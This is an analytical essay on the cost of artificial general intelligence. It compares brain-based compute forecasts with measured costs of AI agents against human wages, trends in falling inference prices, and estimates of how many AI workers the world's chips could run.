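| 10¹⁶ | Models of what each brain region does | $25 | 0 |
| 10¹⁷ | Ten times as much | $250 | 10 |
| 10¹⁸ | A hundred times as much | $2,500 | 19 |
| 10¹⁹ | A thousand calculations per synaptic event | $25,000 | 29 |
| 10²⁰ | Complex neurons that compute constantly, low estimate | $250,000 | 39 |
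| 10²¹ | The same, high estimate | $2.5 million | 48 |

These forecasts depend almost entirely on the choice of row. Each tenfold increase in the brain estimate adds almost ten years, so experts who agree about chips can disagree by half a century about when an AGI becomes affordable. Restrepo's wage cap also depends on the brain estimate. If replacing a worker takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nobody can earn more than $2.50 an hour in a job that an AGI is allowed to do. If it takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, the cap is too high to affect anyone.

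The waits in the bottom rows may be too short, because electricity doesn't get cheaper the way chips do. Running one H100, including its cooling and supporting equipment, uses about ten cents' worth of electricity an hour. If matching the brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, one AI worker needs a million H100s, which use $100,000 of electricity an hour even if the chips are free. They draw around a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that a hundred million such workers would use about as much power as the Earth receives from sunlight.

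They also estimate that training a human-level model would take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations, which would have cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion in 2023. The lower operation count comes from running a brain of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s for the thirty years a person takes to master a difficult occupation. If the cost fell by a factor of 100,000, the top of the range would be $700 billion, which is affordable if one model then works for tens of billions of hours.

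### How the cost step comes to 16 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a high figure for the brain's computing power, but conclude that they don't know how much an AGI would need. They spread their probability evenly over ten bands, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more. An AGI might need less than a brain because an AI in a call centre can do without a sense of smell or the reflexes for catching a ball, but it might need more because evolution has had a very long time to make brains efficient and engineers' first attempts are usually wasteful.

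For chips, they extend the 27 percent trend over fifteen years, which gives a nearly 40-fold improvement and leaves five years to manufacture the improved chips. They expect the trend to slow because the heads of the chip industry say that shrinking transistors has become harder. They estimate a 50 percent chance of a roughly tenfold gain by 2043, a 40 percent chance of a hundredfold gain, and an 8 percent chance of anything better. They give less than a 1 percent chance to a replacement for the silicon transistor, because past improvements to it took 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production.

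Each combination of a band and a chip improvement gives an hourly cost. For example, an AGI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s costs $250 an hour on 2023 chips and $2.50 on chips a hundred times better. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of 16 percent.

The 16 percent total excludes several combinations that come out at exactly $25, including 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on chips ten times better. Counting them as successes raises the estimate for this step to about 25 percent.

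The choice of bands matters more. If the ten bands are just as wide but centred on Carlsmith's figure, running from 10¹¹ to 10²⁰, the chance of getting below $25 rises from 16 percent to about 66 percent under the same assumptions about chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not be shocked by an AGI that ran on so little computing. They say that if a cheap AGI exists by 2043, it will almost certainly be because it needs far less computing than a brain.

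### Chips, power and regulation

The 46 percent estimate for chips and power assumes that the cost step has succeeded, so each AI worker needs only 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and chips are a hundred times better than the H100. The goal is for AI to do about a trillion hours of work a year, or 10 percent of the world's total.

This would take between 300,000 and 30 million silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, and between 30 and 3,000 large power stations. In 2022 the world made about 2 million of the most advanced wafers, and Nvidia's data-centre chips used around 20,000 wafers a year. Training could require anything from 20,000 wafers to a billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore consider seven levels of need, all equally likely. They are almost sure that industry could supply the three lowest, put the chance at about one in three for the fourth, and nearly rule out the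 three highest. Averaged over all seven levels, the probability that industry could supply enough is 46 percent.

They admit that the figure for regulation is a guess. To support it, they list technologies that people invented and then held back, such as nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s. Besides the fear for jobs, they mention pressure from rival states and possible objections to owning and deleting minds that seem human. They still think it more likely than not that governments will let the technology proceed, because the economic benefits would be so large. Since the deadline is close, even a short delay could mean missing it. The step covers decisions that slow AI as a whole, so a licensing rule for a single occupation would hardly change the figure.

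### What each step contributes

If the cost step were certain to succeed, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast would rise from 0.4 percent to 2.5 percent. Making the supply of chips and power certain as well would raise it to 5.4 percent, and removing the risk of regulation would bring it to 7.8 percent. A reader could therefore reject everything they write about cost, supply and regulation and still end up below 10 percent because of the other seven steps.

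The brain estimate affects the final number less than it affects the cost. Using the 66 percent from the bands around Carlsmith's figure gives a total of 1.6 percent, which rises to 3.6 percent if chips and power are also treated as certain.

The forecast depends heavily on the deadline. For 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the probability of the cost step to 75 percent and of the chip step to 99 percent, and they drop the learning step because there would be time to train an AGI at human speed. The total probability becomes 41 percent. Sanders guessed 3 percent when asked about 2053. In their view, the limits are likely to last for decades but probably not for a century.

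### Steps that depend on one another

Many readers objected to the method of multiplying probabilities, since multiplying enough of them gives a tiny result for almost any event, including ones that have happened. This is a serious problem when the steps have a common cause. Better algorithms would help AI learn faster, make it cheaper to run and give robots better control, so if one of these steps succeeds, the others probably will too.

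Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they allowed for this, because each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For instance, their 46 percent for chips is far higher than it would be without a cheap AGI to run on them.

Critics found places where the allowance seems incomplete. Most of the risk from war comes from Taiwan, which made almost all advanced chips in 2023. But the steps before the war step already assume an enormous expansion of chip-making, much of which would probably be elsewhere. Sanders agreed that the figure for war might rely too heavily on where chips are made today.

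The separation of algorithms from cost is harder to defend. More computing can often make up for a worse algorithm, so "the algorithms exist" has no clear meaning without a limit on how much computing they may use. Sanders explained that the 60 percent referred to algorithms that work with realistic amounts of time and computing. But then part of the difficulty of making AGI affordable is counted twice, in the first step and again in the third.

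### Paths the ten steps leave out

Five of the ten steps cover ways progress could go wrong, and none covers a way it could go unexpectedly well. One critic added three of the latter: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by a brilliant but expensive AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5 percent chance of putting delayed progress back on schedule, the chance that at least one does so is 14 percent, which raises the total forecast from 0.4 to about 14 percent. With a 1 percent chance for each, the total is still about 3 percent.

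Sanders called it very reasonable to include such events. However, the 5 percent figures have no better basis than the ones they correct, and they rest on the assumption that any one of these events would be enough to meet the deadline. In most scenarios that miss the deadline, cheap AGI is decades away, so a boom that speeds up progress by five years wouldn't help. But a war that delays progress by five years could easily make a schedule with no slack miss the deadline.

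The second of the three matters most for an expensive AGI, because an AGI that designed better chips could lower its own cost until price no longer limited its use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that this would happen quickly. They think research is limited more by money than by a lack of clever people, since nobody pays millions of existing clever people to design chips, and that an AGI costing as much as a human researcher wouldn't change that. Critics replied that such an AGI would work around the clock and could pass on what it learned to every other copy.

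### Whether the brain is the right yardstick

Estimates of the brain's computing power can also be tested against tasks that computers can already do. Vision occupies a large part of the brain, so if a brain runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s or more, matching human sight should take millions of times more computing power than anyone has ever used for it. Yet by 2023 AI equalled people on many tests of image recognition.

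Driving gives a similar result. It uses sight, prediction, planning and control, so it might occupy 1 to 10 percent of the brain. On the high estimate, that share would amount to at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. According to one critic, the computers in self-driving cars ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times less.

Sanders called this an excellent argument and wondered whether to revise the estimate. He defended it by saying that the cars of 2023 drove well only on streets their makers had mapped and simulated in advance. A person can drive in an unfamiliar city, understand a firefighter waving traffic past a burning car, and learn to do this with far less practice. Those abilities might account for most of the computing. He may be right, but this defence makes the brain estimate hard to test, because any task a computer does with little computing can be set aside as not requiring real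 understanding.

### An estimate from language models

The cost of an AGI can also be estimated from an existing model instead of the brain. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost six cents for a thousand tokens of output, where a token is about three quarters of a word. If a human-level model cost 300 times as much to train as GPT-4, or tens of billions of dollars, and its running cost rose by the same factor, a thousand tokens would cost $18. A model that "thinks" at the speed of human speech, 130 words a minute, would produce about 10,400 tokens an hour, which would cost $187, or roughly $200.

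At that price an AGI would replace top lawyers and chief executives but hardly anyone else. The estimate is probably too high in one respect. Developers with more compute for training normally spend about half of the increase, measured in orders of magnitude, on a larger model and the rest on more data. Only the larger model makes each token more expensive. A 300-fold increase in training compute would then raise the running cost about 17-fold, and the AGI would cost about $11 an hour.

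It may be too low in another respect. Nobody knows how many tokens an hour of human work requires. A model that reasons at length can write far more than a person could say aloud, and ten times as many tokens would mean ten times the cost. The 300-fold increase is also a guess. Even so, $11 to $200 is a much narrower range than $2.50 to $2.5 million, and it is based on a price that customers paid.

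### The assumptions three years later

As of December 2026, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's doubts about algorithms look too strong. In 2023 they wrote that something fundamental was missing, and cited the unreliability of GPT-4. Agents can now often do a day or more of skilled programming. The trials at Epoch AI show that reliability remains a problem, but a 60 percent probability of finding the necessary algorithms in the remaining seventeen years seems low.

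The learning step has held up less well, at least for work on a computer. Models learned to program without a twenty-year apprenticeship. Developers had them attempt huge numbers of problems in parallel and trained them on the successes, which is close to what critics had said would work. This method works when a program can check the answer within minutes. Its success is weaker evidence about the jobs that worried Allyn-Feuer and Sanders most, such as teaching children to swim, where feedback is slow and a mistake can be fatal.

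Self-driving cars were their main example of AI falling short of its promises. They collected 31 predictions made between 1940 and 2023, and judged 27 too optimistic and the other four undecided. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. In 2023 Sanders said that robotaxis all over the United States by 2030, but in few other countries, would fit his existing view. He said only rapid expansion into new countries, with unfamiliar signs and rules, would make him much more optimistic about AGI. So far, the rollout has been closer to the first scenario.

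Falling chip prices could not have closed the gap. At 27 percent a year, computing per dollar would have risen about 2.3-fold between May 2023 and December 2026, and running a brain's worth of computing at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would still cost over $100,000 an hour. Latent.Space puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra working as an AI engineer at under $6 an hour. At 2023 prices, $6 an hour buys 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and on the trend it would buy about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ today. Unless OpenAI sells far below cost, a good deal of skilled engineering takes tens of thousands of times less computing than the low end of the paper's range for the brain. Physical work and the parts of office jobs that AI still does badly may need more, but for software at least, Carlsmith's figure has been the better guide.

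Treating algorithms, learning and cost as certain now, which is generous, would leave a probability of 10.4 percent from the remaining seven steps. That barely reaches the bottom of the range that the contest's judges started with. The least likely of the seven steps would be chips and power, at 46 percent, followed by robots, at 60 percent.

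## Measured costs of AI work compared with human wages

Estimates based on the human brain put the cost of an AGI anywhere from $2.50 to $2.5 million an hour. AI agents now complete many tasks that people are paid to do, so researchers can compare the agents' costs directly with human wages. The comparison covers only work that AI can already do, but it can show whether AI gets more expensive relative to people as it gets more capable. If it does, the first AGI could well cost more than the workers it could replace.

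Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this possibility in a February 2025 essay on inference for Forethought. Unnamed employees of the leading AI companies had reported that using more compute for training now brought only modest gains. Ord suggested a rule of thumb that using ten times as much compute for inference has about the same effect as using five times as much for training. Matching a hundredfold increase in training compute would then take about 700 times as much inference on every task, so a task that used to cost ten cents would cost $70.

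Using more inference per copy also means that fewer copies can run on the same chips. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revision of the essay, treats this as roughly equivalent to running the same number of copies more slowly, since the chips do the same amount of work per day. For an employer, though, a hundredfold slowdown would make a five-minute draft take about eight hours.

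AI can use more inference per task without becoming less competitive. If one job takes a person ten times as long as another and costs ten times as much to do with an AI agent, the agent's cost relative to the person's wages is the same for both. Ord's prediction therefore depends on whether the cost of running the AI grows faster than the human time it replaces.

### How METR measures ability

METR's time horizons make this testable, because each task in the suite comes with the time a human expert needs for it, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. METR fits a curve to an agent's results to show how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. An agent that succeeds at nine in ten quarter-hour tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and one in ten of the sixteen-hour tasks has a horizon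 of two hours. METR explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and that agents typically finish them several times faster than people do.

METR's time horizon does not account for cost. METR gives each agent enough tokens that more would barely raise its success rate. A July note on ways to measure ability (METR, 2026) describes this as roughly equivalent to reporting a score at the highest reasonable level of spending. When Ord asked for the cost data, METR told him that it sometimes spent just enough to reach the point where more tokens barely help, and sometimes many times more. The total cost of testing a model therefore doesn't show the minimum cost of reaching the same performance.

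### Ord's hourly rates

METR had, however, published a chart with its GPT-5 results that plotted time horizon against spending per task. In December 2025, Ord used it in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* to calculate hourly rates, dividing each budget per task by the time horizon an agent reached with it. GPT-5 needed about $10 a task to reach a horizon of 45 minutes, which is $13 an hour. To reach two hours, less than three times as long, it needed about $240 a task, 24 times as much, which is $120 an hour.

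On the same chart, a human software engineer cost about $120 an hour regardless of task length. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most economical and $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. The cost of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 40 cents an hour to $13 an hour at the point where more spending barely helped.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, each new record would show what AI could do at great expense, and employers would have to wait for the price to fall before they could use AI for that work.

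Ord listed several weaknesses in the analysis. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. The chart covered only a few models, and some of them submitted their answers only when their budget was nearly gone, so the chart does not show how early they had found them. Ord also did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would have been the most direct test.

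### What a successful task costs

Anders Cairns Woodruff's *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* reaches the opposite conclusion from individual attempts in METR's data (discussed in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). For each model, Woodruff took the tasks it had completed with lengths close to its time horizon, and divided the cost of the tokens by the cost of a person doing the same task. For recent leading models, the median ratio was about 3 percent. It showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

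The two results differ because Ord divided a spending limit by a time horizon. Suppose an agent has a spending limit of $10 a task and a horizon of one hour. METR raises the limit to $40, and the agent completes a few six-hour tasks for $35 each. Those successes raise the fitted curve and lengthen the horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides the $40 limit, which the agent needs for the six-hour tasks, by 1.6 hours to get $25 an hour. But the tasks that take a person 1.6 hours may still cost only $1 each when the agent does them, or about 60 cents an hour.

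GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, which is 1 percent or less of what an engineer would earn for the same work at $120 an hour. By Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon of that length. Woodruff calculated that Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Errors that vary this much between models could also create a false trend.

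Woodruff's figures are the better guide to an average bill. Ord's hourly rates are still of some use to an employer who can't tell in advance which tasks will be expensive. To get everything the agent is capable of, that employer has to set the spending limit high enough for the most expensive tasks, even though most tasks will cost far less.

Woodruff's method also has a selection effect. Among tasks that take a person two hours, an agent probably succeeds at those that are easy for it, which are also cheap, and the ones it fails drop out of the sample. When Woodruff counted failed attempts, the median ratio rose for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are also expensive, and barely changed for most other models. The ratios were still well below 1 at the 80 percent horizon, where models succeed at most tasks and there is less room for selection.

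In the most convincing check, Woodruff capped spending at a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost, counted any task that exceeded the cap as a failure, and recalculated the horizons. Tight caps shortened them only modestly. Since 2024 the horizons had doubled about every three months, both under every cap and with no cap. If progress had depended on heavy spending, the capped horizons would have grown more slowly than the uncapped ones.

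Both analyses use METR's tasks, which over-represent software, and neither includes the time someone would spend checking the output. Woodruff also had to estimate most bills from list prices, assuming that agents read about as many tokens as they write. An error in that assumption could change the 3 percent figure considerably but would be less likely to hide a steep upward trend.

### Paying for failed attempts

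At its 50 percent horizon an agent fails half the time, and the failures cost money too. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combined this with an earlier observation of Ord's, that an agent's chance of success seems to halve with each additional stretch of a fixed length. If *h* is the time horizon and *t* the length of the task, then

chance of success = (1/2) raised to the power *t* / *h*

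average attempts per success = 2 raised to the power *t* / *h*

The cost of hiring a person grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's cost per success grows exponentially, so people are cheaper for sufficiently long tasks. The costs below use Woodruff's cost ratio of 3 percent for each attempt.

| Length of task | Chance of success | Average attempts | Cost per success, as a share of the human price |
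|---|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 50% | 2 | 6% |
| 2 horizons | 25% | 4 | 12% |
| 4 horizons | 6% | 16 | 48% |
| 5 horizons | 3% | 32 | 96% |
| 6 horizons | 1.6% | 64 | 192% |

The agent stays cheaper than a person on tasks up to about five times as long as its horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, roughly that of the newest models, the limit is 200 hours of human work, or five working weeks. Stakenborg's own inputs were less favourable to the agent, with a five-hour horizon and a higher cost per attempt. With those inputs, the agent cost half as much as a person on an eight-hour task but 40 times as much on a 40-hour task.

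A longer horizon increases the length of the longest affordable task more than a proportional price cut does. If the price of an attempt fell tenfold, the agent would stay cheaper than a human on tasks up to 8.4 horizons long instead of five, so the longest affordable task would be only about 1.7 times as long. If the horizon grew tenfold and the cost ratio stayed the same, that task would be ten times as long. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year.

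These calculations assume that recognising a failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that a person takes a tenth as long to check each attempt as to do the task. Each attempt then costs 13 percent of the human price instead of 3, and the agent stays cheaper only up to about three horizons. Even if the AI cost nothing, the limit would rise only to 3.3 horizons. Once checking costs more than inference, cheaper AI makes little difference to which tasks are worth handing over.

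The calculations also assume that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. In practice, an agent may always succeed at some tasks and never at others. Retrying is then pointless, and it makes sense to let the agent try once and give its failures to a person. At one horizon, this costs 3 percent of the human price for the attempt plus the full human price half the time, or 53 percent on average, compared with 6 percent in the table. At four horizons, it costs 97 percent. Trying the agent first still saves money up to five horizons, as before, but the savings are much smaller.

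Dividing a task into stages can lower the cost of AI work. A task of four horizons costs 48 percent of the human price when the agent has to get all of it right in one attempt, but 6 percent when it is split into four stages of one horizon each, with a free and reliable test after every stage. Programmers can often arrange such tests, but someone planning a merger or writing a history of a town usually can't, because a mistake in the first stage may only show up in the last.

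### When more spending stops helping

In July, METR (2026) proposed a direct measure of how agents compare with people as the budget grows. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, and the agent is better value only below it. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

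Two experienced contestants told METR that making the training run 1 percent faster took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had agents try to improve the March 2026 record, a training run of about 86 seconds, at a total cost of more than $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, so a company with a budget of $10,000 would have done better to hire a person.

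Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, because the agents had constant access to a cluster of H100 chips to test their ideas. METR considers this setup wasteful but doubts that a more efficient one would change the expenditure horizon much, since the agents had largely stopped improving by the end of the runs.

METR compares the pattern to picking apples in an orchard. An agent picks the apples it can reach faster and more cheaply than a person, but sending it back once they are gone brings in very little. The retry model leaves this out because it gives every new attempt the same chance of success as the last. The human estimates are rough and rest on two interviews and a language model's judgement of past contributions. Stronger models have come out since.

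The results are consistent with two kinds of expensive AGI. One could do every job but would cost more than a person from the start. The other would be cheap for the routine part of each job and very expensive for the rest, so an employer would use it immediately for the routine part and keep staff for the remainder.

### Prices in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model on general sale, is expensive by recent standards. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the model took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on a set of nine benchmarks. It wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these prices are considerably lower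 than Fable 5.1's, and customers who pay double get the output 2.5 times as fast.

Combined with a person's hourly rate, these figures show how long a task must take that person before the AI is cheaper. At $26.54, the AI is cheaper than a lawyer who bills $500 an hour if the task would take the lawyer more than about three minutes. For a clerk on $20 an hour, the threshold is about 80 minutes. The figures don't give a cost per human-equivalent hour, because they don't include the time a person would need.

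The clerk's employer would probably choose another model. Mowshowitz finds that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. O'Shei recommends sending each task to a cheap, fast model first and using an expensive one only when the cheap model gets stuck. The price of the best model then affects only the hardest part of the work.

Most tests of AI on professional work outside software report the quality of the work but don't compare its cost with human wages. Kan and colleagues built GDPx from 206 tasks supplied by 14 specialised companies. The tasks cover eleven fields, including law, finance, biology, materials science and chip design. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be worth paying for, and left out government and real estate. GDPx is therefore useful to buyers in those fields, but it is a poor sample of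 the tasks an AGI would face across the economy.

In professional work, the time spent correcting an AI's output can matter more than the model's price, since even the models in Hong's trials fell short of an employee's standard. Suppose an analyst who earns $50 an hour takes four hours to write a memo, at a cost of $200. If an AI drafts it for $26.54 and the analyst spends an hour correcting it, the total is about $77. If the corrections take three and a half hours, the total is about $202, so the employer saves nothing. Even a free AI would save only $25 in that case.

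### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Ord looked at newly released models that were among the best at the time, but buyers who wait pay less. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a February reply to Ord, accepts that the first AI to do a difficult task may be expensive. It estimates, very roughly, that the price of reaching a given level of ability then falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

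One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, though each token cost nearly three times as much. The total cost therefore fell threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Developers lower the cost of AI work by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason in fewer words, and producing each token with less computing. Better chips also lower it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate annual gains of about 1.5 times from hardware and about 3 times from more efficient models. Together, these would cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by at least a factor of four each year.

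A larger Epoch AI study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), found an even faster fall. It tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that this price fell 13-fold a year on average. The price of scoring 75 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within eighteen months. Prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Part of the early fall may be shrinking profit margins, if companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

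*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline across the whole market. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores. The price per token for a given level of ability fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 59 percent. Half of the fall came in two months when important new models were released, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026.

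Part of the gap arises because the studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale, including ones that few well-informed buyers would choose for that ability. Zhu's main figure is also a price per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. When Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, the data were too thin to show a decline. They also can't refute the 13-fold figure, because they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at their level.

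Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in the price of useful work. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks but are more brittle elsewhere. It also warns that below some size a model may be unable to act as a capable agent. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that real work also requires retries, checks and somebody to approve the result, and expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly. The memo example supports this, because lower token prices don't make the analyst's hour of corrections cheaper.

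Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies make losses, so their investors pay part of each customer's bill. If a company charged half its costs and prices were falling fivefold a year, ending the subsidy would return prices to their level of about five months earlier. A steady subsidy therefore wouldn't change the trend much, but a growing one would make the technology seem to improve faster than it does.

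### From $2,500 an hour to $50

How long a high price would protect jobs depends mostly on which of these rates applies. Suppose the first AGI costs $2,500 an hour and the people it could replace earn $50. The price has to fall 50-fold, which takes

years = log(2,500 / 50) / log(yearly improvement)

| Yearly improvement | What it measures | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 1.5 |
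| 10 times | Fixed ability, high estimate (Epoch AI) | 1.7 |
| 5 times | Fixed ability, low estimate (Epoch AI) | 2.4 |
| 4 times | Hardware and more efficient models (Genewein and colleagues) | 2.8 |
| 1.7 times | Tokens of a given quality across the market (Zhu) | 7.7 |
| 1.5 times | Hardware alone (Genewein and colleagues) | 9.6 |
| 1.27 times | Computing per dollar, from the H100 and its predecessor | 16 |

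Brain-based forecasts that count only cheaper chips use the bottom row, so they predict long waits. Whether an AGI's price could fall faster depends on why it was expensive. If it cost $2,500 because it reasoned at great length, developers could shorten the reasoning or train a smaller model to imitate it, as they do now, and the price could fall to $50 in two or three years. If the work required a minimum number of operations per second that software could not reduce, as the higher brain estimates imply, the same fall would take ten to sixteen years.

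The evidence favours the shorter wait for office work that someone can check, but it is weaker for other work. Even within Roodman and Bye's benchmarks, prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and only 7 to 10 for games. None of the rates in the table covers robots, and language models using fewer tokens would not make robots' motors and joints cheaper.

As its price fell, an AGI would undercut the highest-paid workers first, the reverse of what happened with most earlier machines. If it started at $2,500 an hour and its price fell fivefold each year, it would undercut a surgeon on $250 an hour after 1.4 years, an office worker on $50 after 2.4 and someone on $5 after 3.9. At Zhu's slower rate, undercutting the surgeon would take 4.5 years and the worker on $5 about 12.

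Raising the starting price a hundredfold, to $250,000 an hour, would little more than double the time needed to reach $50, from 2.4 years to 5.3 at a fivefold yearly improvement. An error in the yearly rate of improvement matters more. These calculations also assume that the rental price of chips declines at its normal rate. If a shortage doubled the price of computing every year relative to that trend, a fivefold yearly improvement would shrink to 2.5-fold, and getting from $2,500 to $50 would take 4.3 years.

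## How many AI workers the world's chips could run

*Counting AGIs* argues that the effect of AGI depends heavily on how many copies can run at once. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have almost the same effect as doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

### Counting the chips

Chip companies rarely disclose exactly how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers in *AI Chip Sales*, mostly from company accounts. The estimates cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of the world's AI computing. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue from AI computing by the estimated prices of the chips sold. For example, revenue of $10 billion at $25,000 a chip would mean 400,000 chips. It then compares its totals with Nvidia's statement that the company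 had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

Other companies reveal less. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Google's purchases from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies its chips. For Amazon, it starts with two data-centre campuses that hold about 1.3 million chips, according to satellite data and company statements, and estimates that these are about half of all chips of that type.

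To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers) each chip can do per second at most, compared with Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100s. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, which is equivalent to about five months of growth at recent rates.

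By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take time to install. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales keep growing at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, total sales will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. If installation takes a quarter, a little over 40 million of those chips will be running by then.

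### Why the growth rates differ

The number of AI chips can double every year, unlike the human population. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* describes this as the core of the argument that AI could make growth explosive. The chips' growth rate depends on the period and on what one counts.

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 4.1, but its trend line is for the computing power sold each quarter. That period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, which is a better guide to the next few years because it leaves out that surge. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically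 significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, whose sales aren't yet in the figures.

In November, Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold. The figures differ because the first counts only arithmetic operations. An agent that has been working on a program for hours also needs quick access to a long record of files and earlier steps. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that such long sessions fill up the chips' fast memory, so data has to move to slower memory and between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* therefore introduces a new index of inference performance that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Newer chips show a larger improvement on this index than on arithmetic alone.

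### AI workers by operations

The simplest way to estimate how many AI workers the world's chips could run is to divide their total computing speed by the speed one worker needs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* cites an estimate of 10²² FLOP/s for the total in 2025. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and perhaps achieves half that in practice, so the 40 million H100-equivalents running in late 2026 supply about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s.

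An AI worker can run day and night, so the right comparison is with the number of people working at any given moment. That number averages 1.1 billion if people work about 10 trillion hours a year, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. The last two columns of the table show how long AI workers would take to match it. The first of these columns assumes that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. The second assumes that better software also cuts the computing power each worker needs by a factor of three a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate.

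| FLOP/s per AI worker | AI workers, 2025 | AI workers, late 2026 | Share of human work | Years to equal it, chips alone | Years, chips and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10 million | 40 million | 3.5% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 million | 4 million | 0.35% | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.0035% | 11.2 | 5.1 |

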